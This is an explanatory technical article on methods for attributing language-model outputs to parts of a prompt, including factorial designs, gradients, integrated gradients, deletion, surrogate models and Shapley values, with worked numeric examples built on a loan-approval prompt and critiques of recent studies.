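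The simple regression explained 72% of the variation for Mistral and 76% for GPT-OSS. But for the bare question, with no instruction or examples, it estimates the ratio as 1.60 for Mistral and 3.32 for GPT-OSS, when the ratio is 1 by definition. Its coefficients are averages over all the prompts, so they can poorly predict the effect of adding one component to the bare question. Lauziere and colleagues also found that the coefficients correlated with Shapley values at 0.97 and 0.997. This gives some support to the ranking, but both methods summarise the same 8,192 measurements, so the agreement doesn't test whether the results hold for other questions.

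Such averages also depend on which prompts the researcher includes. Averages from conjoint experiments, in which people judge profiles with randomly varied attributes, likewise depend on the mix of profiles. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes the usual measure in these experiments, the average marginal component effect, as the average effect of changing one attribute while the joint distribution of the others stays the same. Suppose a co-signer raises the probability of approval by 0.40 for poor applicants and by 0.05 for rich ones. A design with equal numbers of poor and rich applicants gives an average effect of 0.225. If one real applicant in ten is poor, the average effect in practice is 0.085.

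Full designs quickly become too large. Eight fields with two values each need 256 prompts, but with five values each they need 390,625. *TCARD* (2026) describes how to choose a small, nearly balanced subset. In its test, each prompt used exactly three of 15 optional components, such as a role or a request to check the answer. The researchers ran 21 of the 455 possible combinations on the same 200 maths problems, which took 4,200 model calls instead of 91,000. Because the number of components was fixed, adding one always meant leaving out another, so the results can show which components are better than others, but not whether adding one to an existing prompt helps.

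The researcher also has to independently vary anything that would otherwise change along with the feature of interest. A more detailed role description, for example, is usually longer. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) therefore treats prompt length and persona detail as separate factors in an experiment on a DeepSeek model, so that their effects aren't confused with those of the role design.

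A factorial design removes correlation from the test set, but not from what the model learned. In the model's training text, people who are still at school are rarely retired. The researcher can tell that a change in the output came from the job field, but the model still has to extrapolate on the retired schoolgirl. A full factorial design may contain more impossible combinations than a random shuffle. The researcher can avoid most of them by choosing values that fit together, such as adult applicants whose notes would suit any of the jobs, but the results then apply only to such applicants.

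### When the model's answers are random

Log-probabilities are not always available, and a long answer may not have a single correct wording. The researcher then has to compare written answers, which can differ from run to run even with the same prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that sampling only one answer per prompt mixes this random variation with the effect of the prompt, so studies that do this may overestimate the prompt's effect.

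Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose a test that allows for random answers and needs no access to the model's internals. They call it distribution-based sensitivity analysis. To score one word in a prompt, the software:

1. finds the word's nearest neighbours, which are the words with the most similar embeddings;
2. replaces the word with one of these neighbours;
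3. collects many answers to the original prompt and many to the altered one;
4. converts each answer into an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings are close together;
5. measures how far apart the two sets of answers are, and calculates a p-value;
6. repeats this for the other neighbours and averages the results.

For step 5, they use the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between answers from different sets, minus the average distance within each set. If answers from different sets are 0.30 apart on average, and answers within the two sets are 0.20 and 0.22 apart, the energy distance is 2 × 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.22 = 0.18. If the replacement has no effect, answers differ as much within the sets as between them, so the energy distance is close to zero.

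Unlike permutation importance, the test scores the words of a single prompt, needs no correct answers, and makes only small changes. It might replace "student" with a nearest neighbour such as "pupil", but not with "retired". A low score therefore means that the exact word hardly matters, but the model may still rely heavily on the applicant's occupation. The test also changes only one word at a time, so "still at school" stays in the prompt when "student" changes. Rauba and colleagues suggest extending the test to groups of words, and note that the extended test could not treat the groups as independent.

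Sampling makes the test expensive. A prompt of 50 words, with five neighbours per word and 20 answers per version, needs 5,020 answers.

The evidence for the method is limited. In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues ranked words by their scores in seven models, and the rank correlations between models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44. They interpret this to mean that the models are sensitive to different words. But if most true effects are close to zero, the word rankings depend largely on chance, and two models would disagree even if they behaved identically. Comparing two independent runs of the same model would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

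### Shuffling the inputs of a second model

Some research on language models reports permutation importance for a separate model that predicts how well the language model will do. In *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that ask a language model to classify software requirements. Each prompt defines functional requirements, which describe what the software should do, and non-functional requirements, which cover qualities such as speed or security. They used another language model to paraphrase 100 pairs of definitions into 9,000 variants, then tested every variant on 625 requirements with five language models, a total of about 28 million classifications.

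They then described each variant by 124 linguistic measurements, such as average word length and the proportion of verbs, and trained a random forest to predict the language models' accuracy from them. The forest explained about 42% of the variation in F1, a common measure of classification accuracy. When they shuffled the values of each measurement across the variants, the proportion of noun compounds, such as "performance efficiency", had the highest importance, followed by average word length.

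These scores measure how much the forest relies on each measurement. No language model received a shuffled prompt at this stage, and the forest is an imperfect stand-in for the language models because it explains only 42% of the variation. Even that figure may be too high. Motger and colleagues balanced the training and test data by type of paraphrase but not by original definition, so variants of the same definition could appear in both. The forest may have learned to recognise definitions that work badly, possibly in part by their compounds.

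Many of the 124 measurements overlap, and Motger and colleagues warn that correlation may distort their importance scores. Four basic measurements, including word and sentence length, had the highest average importance of any group, but a forest trained on those four alone explained only 0.3% of the variation. The rankings for the five language models were very similar, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.95, but all five come from the same 9,000 prompts and the same correlated measurements, so a distortion in one would probably appear in the others.

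Motger and colleagues advise prompt writers to use fewer noun compounds. To test this advice, they would have to rewrite definitions with fewer compounds, keep the other properties as constant as possible, and rerun the language models. Their model-written paraphrases don't isolate single properties. Only 31% of the targeted measurements both fell in paraphrases meant to lower them and rose in paraphrases meant to raise them.

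A second model can also take the language model's internal activity as input. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) trains a small network to detect false answers from a language model's hidden states, attention patterns and token probabilities. Shuffling one of these inputs would show how much the detector relies on it, but not which words in the question led to the false answer.

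## Gradient attribution, step by step

Gradient attribution calculates how sensitive the output is to each token without changing the prompt, whereas shuffling and resampling rerun the model with different words. It scores all tokens at once with one forward pass through the network and one backward pass, which uses the same algorithm as training. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed an example on a single graphics card at 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. The drawback is that a gradient describes how the output responds to very small changes in the embeddings, which no user can make.

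### From a gradient to one score per token

A token's embedding contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the gradient has a slope for each of them. To rank tokens, an analyst has to combine each token's slopes into one score. In a small example, the token "student" has a two-number embedding, (0.5, −1.0), and the slopes of the log-probability of "refuse" are (0.4, 0.3).

The gradient norm is the length of the list of slopes, here √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. It is the fastest rate at which the output can change when the embedding moves a short distance in any direction. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) add up the absolute values of the slopes instead, which gives 0.7. Neither version can be negative, so the score doesn't show whether "student" makes a refusal more or less likely.

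Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds the products: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−1.0) = −0.1. The negative score suggests that "student" makes a refusal slightly less likely. In a linear model, this score is exactly what the token adds to the output compared with an embedding of zeros. In a neural network, it roughly approximates the effect of deleting the token. The score can disagree completely with the gradient's norm. With an embedding of (0.6, −0.8), the products would cancel to zero, while the norm would still be 0.5.

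Ye and colleagues score a passage by adding up the scores of its tokens. This favors long passages if the scores are norms, because every token adds to the total. Signed scores can cancel, so a passage with strong evidence in both directions may score near zero.

To compare two answers, the analyst can take the gradient of the difference between their log-probabilities. In the loan prompt, this would show which words favor "refuse" over "approve" and leave out words that merely make any decision more likely.

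### Saturation

A gradient can be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

As x rises from 0 to 1, the output also rises from 0 to 1. Above x = 1 the function is saturated, and the output stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient norm and gradient times input are both zero, even though lowering x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

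Probabilities flatten in a similar way. If "approve" and "refuse" are the only possible answers, the slope of P(refuse) with respect to the difference between their logits is P(1 − P). This is 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely and about 0.001 when one has a probability of 99.9%. This factor is the same for every token in a prompt, so it doesn't change the tokens' ranking, but it makes gradients from different prompts hard to compare. Saturation inside the network is a bigger problem because it can flatten the response to one token and not to another.

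### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this problem by adding up gradients on the way to the input. The analyst chooses a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "no information", and moves in a straight line from it to the actual input x:

x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1

By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at a rate of Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Adding up the changes over the whole line gives the total difference in output:

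f(x) − f(x′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x(α))/∂xᵢ dα

Each term of this sum is the integrated-gradients score of one input. The score is the change in that input from the baseline, multiplied by the output's average slope with respect to it along the path. The scores therefore add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual example and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. For text, the analyst adds up the scores for all the numbers in a token's embedding to get one score for the token.

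In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the full change in output.

Software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Five points would be x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at two of them, so the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend comparing the sum with the actual change in output and adding points if the two differ. The extra gradients require a lot of computing resources for large models. *ICE* (2026) leaves integrated gradients out of its tests on models with 7 billion or more parameters because of the memory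 required.

Using more points doesn't help if the output jumps. A function that is 0 below x = 1 and 1 above it has a slope of zero on both sides of the jump, so integrated gradients would give x a score of zero even though the output changed by 1. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, have such jumps because the choice of sub-networks can switch along the path. Nguyen tested one of these models and measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output. The median gap was 56% of the change with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen kept the sub-networks chosen for the real prompt throughout the path, the gap fell to 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200.

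### How the baseline changes the scores

The sixteen-year-old in the loan prompt earns about 300 a month. Suppose that she works 30 hours at 10 an hour, and that a model predicts earnings by multiplying the two numbers. The slope for the wage is the number of hours, and the slope for hours is the wage. Along a straight path, each slope averages the midpoint between its baseline and actual values, so the scores are:

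wage score = (wage − baseline wage) × (hours + baseline hours) / 2

hours score = (hours − baseline hours) × (wage + baseline wage) / 2

| Baseline | Prediction at baseline | Wage score | Hours score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage 0, hours 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Wage 10, hours 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Wage 15, hours 100 | 1,500 | −325 | −875 | −1,200 |

All three rows are correct. With a baseline of zero for both, wage and hours share the credit equally. If the baseline is a person with the same wage and no work, hours get all the credit, because an input that equals its baseline value always scores zero. Compared with someone who works 100 hours at 15 an hour, both scores are negative and the short hours matter most. (Gradient times input gives each feature 300, twice the prediction in total, because it counts the interaction twice, as permutation importance does.)

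Attribution scores can also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On a straight path, x₁ is always smaller, so it receives the whole score of 1. Computing Shapley values means raising the inputs one at a time, in both orders, and averaging the results. Whichever input moves last produces the entire change, so each gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". But they prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal scores when their actual values match and their baseline values match. However, Sarpong and Commey point out that such uniqueness results fix the path and the class of methods in advance. The results also take the baseline as given.

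For images, a black picture is a natural baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings. They admit that this isn't valid text input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents a word with no importance. According to the Bau Lab course notes, alternatives include padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and unrelated text, and the choice can change the scores dramatically.

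A bank could instead use a typical applicant's prompt, provided that both prompts have the same number of tokens. Template words such as "Income:" would then score zero, and the remaining scores would account for the difference between this applicant's result and the typical one. This is probably closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know than a comparison with a prompt of zeros.

### Which output, and which inputs

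Each generated token becomes an input for the next, so Nguyen's Attribution Contract lists five choices an analyst should state: the score to explain, the output it belongs to, what stays fixed, how the model generates text, and which inputs may receive credit.

In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier tokens can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next word. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading the first result as if it were the second. This mistake can lead people to fix the wrong problem. When a summary contains an invented fact, high scores for the summary's own words suggest a problem in how the model continues its own text. Restricting the scores to the source document may instead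 identify the passage that led to the error.

Generated tokens are easy to exclude with integrated gradients. Nguyen uses each generated token's actual embedding as its baseline. These embeddings don't change between baseline and input, so the tokens get an attribution of exactly zero, although the model still processes them.

This leaves out any influence that passes through the generated words. If the model writes "minor" because of "16" and then "refuse" because of "minor", holding "minor" fixed may leave "16" with little credit for "refuse". Explaining the log-probability of the whole answer helps, because it is a sum over the generated words, and "16" receives credit in the term for "minor". But the sum gives the same weight to generated words that had nothing to do with the decision.

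The effect of the output scale depends on the method. The gradient of a probability P is P times the gradient of log P, so for a single prompt both gradients rank the tokens identically. Integrated gradients can rank them differently because P changes along the path, and the probability version gives more weight to points where the answer is likely. This explains why Nguyen's rankings differed between these two scales. The logit differs from both even at a single point, because its gradient leaves out the other tokens in the vocabulary.

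### Jacobian Scopes and in-context examples

Liu and colleagues extend the gradient norm to properties of the output other than a single token's score. Their Semantic Scope is the ordinary gradient norm for the logit of one chosen token. Their Temperature Scope measures how sensitive the model's confidence is to the input. It represents confidence by the length of the network's final hidden vector, which controls how sharply the probabilities peak.

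Fisher Scope scores tokens by their effect on the whole distribution of possible next tokens. Liu and colleagues measure this effect using the curvature of the distance between the current distribution and a changed one. The slope of that distance is zero for every token, because the distance starts at zero, its lowest possible value. They find the direction in which a small change to the final internal numbers alters the distribution most, and compute the gradient norm for that direction. This is useful when many continuations are acceptable, as in translating a difficult line of Dante, where the gradient for one chosen word would explain only that wording.

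In one example, the Semantic Scope attributed a small model's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and a prediction of "conservative" to "the South". Liu and colleagues say this may indicate political bias. But the norm has no sign, so it measures how sensitive the prediction is to "Columbia", not whether the word made "liberal" more likely.

They also compared the new scores with two older gradient methods by blanking out the highest-scoring tokens. The best of the three scopes did significantly better than the better older method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The margins were often small, and the new scores had an advantage because the comparison used the best of three scopes but the better of only two older methods.

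Integrated gradients have had mixed results on in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Ye and colleagues built prompts in which one example settles the rule. For instance, "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" could mean doubling the letters or adding two, but "vvv → vvvvv" shows that the rule is adding two. They tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and checked whether each attribution method gave the decisive example one of the highest scores. The gradient norm often identified it better than integrated gradients did, but no method was reliable across tasks and models.

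Datta, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, report that integrated gradients do reliably capture the influence of individual examples. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement. Ye and colleagues also gave the gradient norm an advantage by applying it to the difference between the right answer and the answer under the wrong rule, but applying integrated gradients only to the right answer. They also used a baseline of zeros for integrated gradients, which might do better with another baseline.

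### Preferences for certain positions and words

Datta and colleagues found that later examples generally receive higher scores. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the gradient norm. Its prompts mix 10 relevant examples with 40 distractors in random order, and the text nearest to the answer has the largest gradients. The model may depend more on nearby text, or the attribution method may favor certain positions.

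In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tried to remove every legitimate reason for an attribution method to prefer some positions or token types over others. They trained two small text classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, on 20-token sequences with random labels. In one dataset, the sequences contained only full stops and commas. Neither a token's position nor its type could help predict the label, so they expected an unbiased method to spread its top-scoring tokens evenly. They trained each classifier with ten random seeds and measured how far the top-scoring tokens were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1.

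For positions in BERT, the distance was 0.53 for the plain gradient and 0.11 for integrated gradients. For full stops and commas in ModernBERT, the plain gradient showed almost no preference, at 0.01, while integrated gradients favored full stops, at 0.10. A method with little bias of one kind can therefore have more of the other.

In another experiment, the classifiers learned to detect statements about cause and effect in three-sentence texts. Each set of three sentences appeared in all six orders, so the sentences' content could not explain a preference for one position. The top-scoring token in BERT still came from the last sentence slightly more often than from the others.

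Kamp and colleagues' experiments don't fully establish their conclusion that such biases come from the attribution methods. A classifier trained on random labels still gives outputs that vary with its input, and it may respond more strongly to some positions because of its architecture or earlier training. The gradient would then correctly reflect the model's greater sensitivity to those positions. Many language models, for example, direct a lot of attention to the first token whatever it is, and Nguyen found that this token received much of the credit assigned to formatting.

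*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that position preferences belong to the model, because they stay stable when the words are scrambled. But a preference built into the attribution method would also stay stable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) allows that the cause could be the model, the method, or both. A researcher could separate these causes by moving the same passage to different places in a prompt and directly measuring how much the output changes. If the output changes little but the passage's attribution score changes a lot, the method is the more likely cause.

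### What correlation does to a gradient

Unlike shuffling, a plain gradient uses a real prompt, so the model never has to process an unrealistic combination such as "retired schoolgirl". But the gradient for one input describes how the output changes when only that input changes. If the inputs always changed together in the training data, the data didn't determine how the model responds when one changes alone.

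Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the outcome is their sum. These three models make the same prediction for every real example, including 2 for the input (1, 1):

| Model | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3x₁ − x₂ | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The data determine only the sum of the two slopes, so the split between them depends on how the model happened to be trained. For a linear model trained by plain gradient descent, the split depends entirely on the starting weights. Because x₁ and x₂ are equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. A model that starts with weights of 0.7 and −0.3 will end with 1.5 and 0.5.

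With imperfect correlation, the data do determine the split, but only weakly, so a small dataset leaves much of it to chance.

Integrated gradients don't solve the problem, even if the whole path is realistic. On a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ and x₂ are equal at every point, so the three models give the same output throughout. Their integrated-gradients scores are still the same as the gradients in the table, because the method averages slopes along the path, and the split between x₁ and x₂ is arbitrary at each point.

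Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that training determines a classifier only along the directions in which the data vary, while many attribution methods respond mainly to the other directions. In high-dimensional data, these other directions may be the majority. Text adds a difficulty because a token's embedding can take only as many values as there are tokens in the vocabulary. No training example contained an embedding slightly different from that of "student", so the data constrain the model's slope at "student" only indirectly.

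For text, integrated gradients also involve extrapolation. Halfway between a baseline of zeros and the loan prompt, every embedding is half its normal size and corresponds to no word. The model's behavior at such points affects the scores, although no user could produce those inputs. The Bau Lab notes describe a 2024 method, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, that makes the intermediate points more plausible by following a curved path closer to real word embeddings. The notes report better results on sentiment and question-answering tasks, but the method doesn't remove the arbitrary split.

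### Do gradients describe the model as it is?

The defence of plain shuffling also applies to gradients, because even an arbitrary split is a fact about the model. If training happened to produce 3x₁ − x₂, then raising x₂ alone lowers the output. Sundararajan and colleagues require two networks to receive the same scores if their outputs are equal for all inputs. The three models in the table agree only when x₁ equals x₂, so this requirement allows them to receive different scores.

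This defence fails for logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same quantity to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity depends on the input. Suppose a model has two possible answers, with a logit of x₁ for "refuse" and 0 for "approve". Adding 4x₂ − x₁ to both gives logits of 4x₂ and 4x₂ − x₁. Their difference is still x₁, so the model gives the same probabilities for every input. But the gradient of the "refuse" logit changes from (1, 0) to (0, 4), so all the credit now goes to x₂, which has no effect on the decision.

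The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not prevent such a shift. The shift does not affect gradients of the log-probability or of the difference between two logits, because the added quantity cancels in both. These are therefore better choices for explaining a decision than the gradient of a single logit, which both the Semantic Scope and Nguyen's main experiments use.

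Even on a suitable scale, a correct slope can be a poor predictor of the effect of larger changes. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a model's output changes the output by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 10. Srinivas and Fleuret give a similar example for gradients of the loss. Integrated gradients are much less sensitive to such ripples. In a model with a single input, this ripple could change the score by at most 0.002, because the score equals the difference between the model's output at that input and at the baseline.

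The defence therefore holds for the narrow claim that a gradient of the log-probability correctly describes how this model responds to tiny changes in its embeddings. That is less useful to an auditor than the corresponding claim for plain shuffling, because an applicant can misstate her job but can't submit an embedding slightly different from that of "student". To learn what the model does without the word "student", the bank has to remove or replace it and run the model again.

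## Removing parts of a prompt: deletion, surrogate models and Shapley values

The effect of deleting part of a prompt depends on which other parts remain. Some methods delete one part and keep the rest, while others delete many parts at once. When a prompt repeats a fact, the choice of method can determine whether the fact appears essential or irrelevant.

### Deleting one part at a time

Leave-one-out deletion removes one part of a prompt x and measures how much less likely the original output y becomes:

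score of part i = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x without part i)

Suppose a model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90 for the full loan prompt, 0.88 without the job field and 0.60 without the note. The job field scores log(0.90/0.88) = 0.02, and the note scores log(0.90/0.60) = 0.41. A negative score would mean the part made a refusal less likely. Scoring a prompt with n parts takes n + 1 model runs, none of which has to generate new text.

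For longer outputs, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the log-probability over the output's tokens. For models that return only text, their software generates a new answer after each deletion and measures how similar it is to the original answer, for example by comparing embeddings. Some of these text-only measures gave explanations close to those based on log-probabilities.

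To save model runs on long documents, Monteiro Paes and colleagues score large units such as paragraphs first, then split only the highest-scoring ones into sentences, phrases or words. This method can miss repeated information. If two paragraphs state the same fact, deleting either one changes the output little, so both may score near zero and never be split.

Deletion identifies text that led to an output, which may differ from text that supports the output. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call the first kind of attribution contributive and the second corroborative. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement, deletion can identify the misread sentence, while a search for supporting text finds nothing. A sentence can also fully support an answer that the model would have given without it.

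### The gradient as the first term of a deletion effect

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) connects deletion with gradients by making deletion gradual. Each part of the prompt gets a weight w, which is 0 when the part is fully present and 1 when it is gone. In a transformer, every token draws information from earlier tokens through attention, which gives each earlier token a share of the total. The method multiplies a part's shares by 1 − w in every layer, then rescales all the shares so that they again add up to 1. At w = 1 no other token can draw on the part, which is equivalent to deleting it while the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

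Let φ(w) be the log-probability of the output when one part has weight w and everything else is fully present. A Taylor series then gives the effect of deleting the part:

φ(1) − φ(0) = φ′(0) + φ″(0)/2 + φ‴(0)/6 + …

The first term is the gradient with respect to w, which differs in value from a gradient with respect to an embedding. If φ(w) = −0.10 − 0.05w − 0.35w², the gradient predicts that deletion will lower the log-probability by 0.05, but the actual fall is 0.40. The second-order term accounts for the remaining 0.35.

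One backward pass gives the first term for every part of the prompt at once. The second-order terms are harder, because the second derivatives form a table H with a row and a column for each part. Single deletions depend only on its diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ, but computing the whole table would take far too long. The solution is to pick a random number gᵢ for each part, with mean 0 and mean square 1. A modified backward pass can compute the product Hg without computing H itself. Multiplying its i-th entry by gᵢ gives:

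gᵢ(Hg)ᵢ = Hᵢᵢgᵢ² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Hᵢⱼgᵢgⱼ

The products gᵢgⱼ average to zero over many random draws, which leaves Hᵢᵢ. Each draw therefore gives a rough estimate for every part at once. Liaw and colleagues extend this to higher-order terms, which require complex random numbers. They then average several draws and directly delete the few parts whose estimates are noisiest.

Their main result is that the number of model calls needed to estimate all deletion effects to within an error ε grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires the terms of the series to shrink quickly, a condition they call stability.

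This is a strong theoretical result, but its practical value is still unclear. With the constants in the proof, guaranteeing an error of at most 1/16 of the stability bound with 99% probability takes about 19,500 calls, so the guarantee saves no calls on a prompt with fewer parts than that. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary run because it carries several orders of derivatives. Far fewer calls may be enough in practice, but the only test used one question, 12 short passages and Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The estimated terms shrank over the first four orders, and eight random draws per trial gave less noisy estimates than an older technique. But Liaw and colleagues measured the effect of the passage containing the answer by deleting it, and estimated the effects of only the other 11. They describe the experiments as extremely minimal and concede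 that deleting all 12 passages one by one might have been faster.

### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

ContextCite deletes many parts at once and fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates how the language model's output responds. The parts are usually sentences:

1. Include or remove each sentence at random, with equal probability.
2. Run the language model on what remains and record the probability P of the original answer.
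3. Convert P to log(P / (1 − P)), which has no upper or lower limit and is therefore easier to fit with a linear formula.
4. Repeat with other random selections, then fit one weight per sentence.

If vₖᵢ is 1 when run k includes sentence i and 0 otherwise, and gₖ is the converted probability in that run, the weights w and intercept c minimise:

Σₖ (gₖ − c − Σᵢ wᵢvₖᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The second part of the formula is a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. With it, the surrogate can fit more weights than there are runs, provided that only a few sentences matter. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the surrogate needed 32 runs. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

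Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify the penalty by showing that few sentences are usually relevant to a statement, even in long contexts. But they count a sentence as relevant only if removing it changes the answer's probability by a factor of at least two. A sentence whose content appears elsewhere in the context will usually fail this test, so some of the apparent sparsity may come from redundancy.

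A ContextCite weight also differs from a leave-one-out score because it describes the average effect of a sentence when about half of the others are missing. These partial prompts may be quite unlike the one the user wrote. Monteiro Paes and colleagues fit a similar surrogate but remove only a few units at a time, which keeps the test prompts closer to the original.

Both kinds of surrogate need new runs for every answer. Attention weights look like a cheaper source of scores, since the model computes them anyway. But Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, point out that simply averaging them works for some models and fails badly for others. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which divides its attention differently, and only some of them follow the information that the answer uses. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θₕ for each head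 h:

score of part i = Σₕ θₕ × (attention from head h to part i while the model writes the answer)

AT2 is trained on 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each, which takes about 64,000 model runs. After training, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini, AT2 predicted deletion effects about as well as surrogates fitted to each prompt with many deletions, and better than the gradient norm. This held even when its training examples came from a general dataset instead of the task being tested.

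AT2 and ContextCite give additive scores, so the predicted effect of removing two passages is the sum of their scores. No set of additive scores can represent a model for which either of two passages is enough.

### Shapley values

Shapley values average over contexts of every size. Let v(S) be the output, for example the log-probability of "refuse", when the prompt contains only the parts in the set S. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, give the standard formula, which for n parts is equivalent to:

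φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ [average of v(S with i) − v(S) over all sets S of k other parts], with k going from 0 to n − 1

Leave-one-out deletion uses only the last of these averages, in which all the other parts are present.

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley derived the formula from four conditions, and it is the only formula that satisfies all of them. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions: the scores must add up to the total effect (efficiency), parts with identical contributions must get equal scores (symmetry), a part that never changes the output must get zero (dummy), and the scores for the sum of two outputs must be the sums of the separate scores (additivity).

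Biccari and colleagues prove that for a model with several outputs, any rule that satisfies these four conditions must score each output separately. A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary, so the bank can't get a single Shapley explanation that combines "approve" and "refuse" unless it first reduces them to one number, such as the difference between their log-probabilities.

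The main practical problem is the number of subsets, which doubles with each added sentence. A prompt with 20 sentences has 1,048,576 subsets, so software normally estimates Shapley values from a sample.

TokenShapley avoids sampling by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour classifier. For every token in the context, it stores the language model's internal representation of the words just before that token. When the language model generates an answer token, the classifier finds the stored representations closest to the model's current one and predicts the next token by a vote among the tokens that followed them. An algorithm can calculate exact Shapley values for this classifier in time proportional to n².

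The resulting scores describe the vote, which can differ greatly from what the language model does. A context token can receive a positive score only if it is identical to the generated token. When the loan model generates "refuse", only the word "refuse" in the instruction "(approve or refuse)" can receive one. The token "16" can't, however strongly it affects the decision. This restriction matters less for answers that copy a name, year or number from the context, the use Xiao and colleagues have in mind. They report accuracy gains of 11–23% over earlier methods in tracing such tokens.

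### One fact in two passages

The loan prompt states twice that the applicant is at school, once in the job field and once in the note. Suppose the model refuses if at least one of these passages says so. Let a be 1 if the job field says so and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the same for the note. The output is then:

f = a + b − ab

It is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. For this applicant a and b are both 1, so f = 1.

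The gradient of f with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0. The gradient with respect to b is also 0.

Deleting one passage at a time gives both passages a score of 0, because the remaining passage keeps the output at 1. Deleting both lowers the output from 1 to 0. With deletion weights w₁ = 1 − a and w₂ = 1 − b, the output is f = 1 − w₁w₂. The product w₁w₂ is zero whenever either passage is fully present, so even a perfect estimate of every single-deletion effect would miss it.

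**Integrated gradients**, with a baseline that contains neither passage, raises a and b together from 0 to 1. The slope for a falls from 1 to 0 and averages one half, so each passage scores one half.

If the job field is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the note adds nothing. In the other order, the note gets all the credit. Each one's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is one half. Efficiency and symmetry alone force this result, since the scores must add up to 1 and be equal.

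**Surrogate.** Adding the job field changes the output by 1 when the note is missing and by 0 when the note is present. Random deletions make these cases equally common, so a surrogate fitted without a penalty gives each input a weight of one half. Its intercept is 0.25, so it predicts 1.25 for the full prompt and 0.25 for the empty one. An analyst can see that the additive formula doesn't fit by comparing such predictions with the real outputs.

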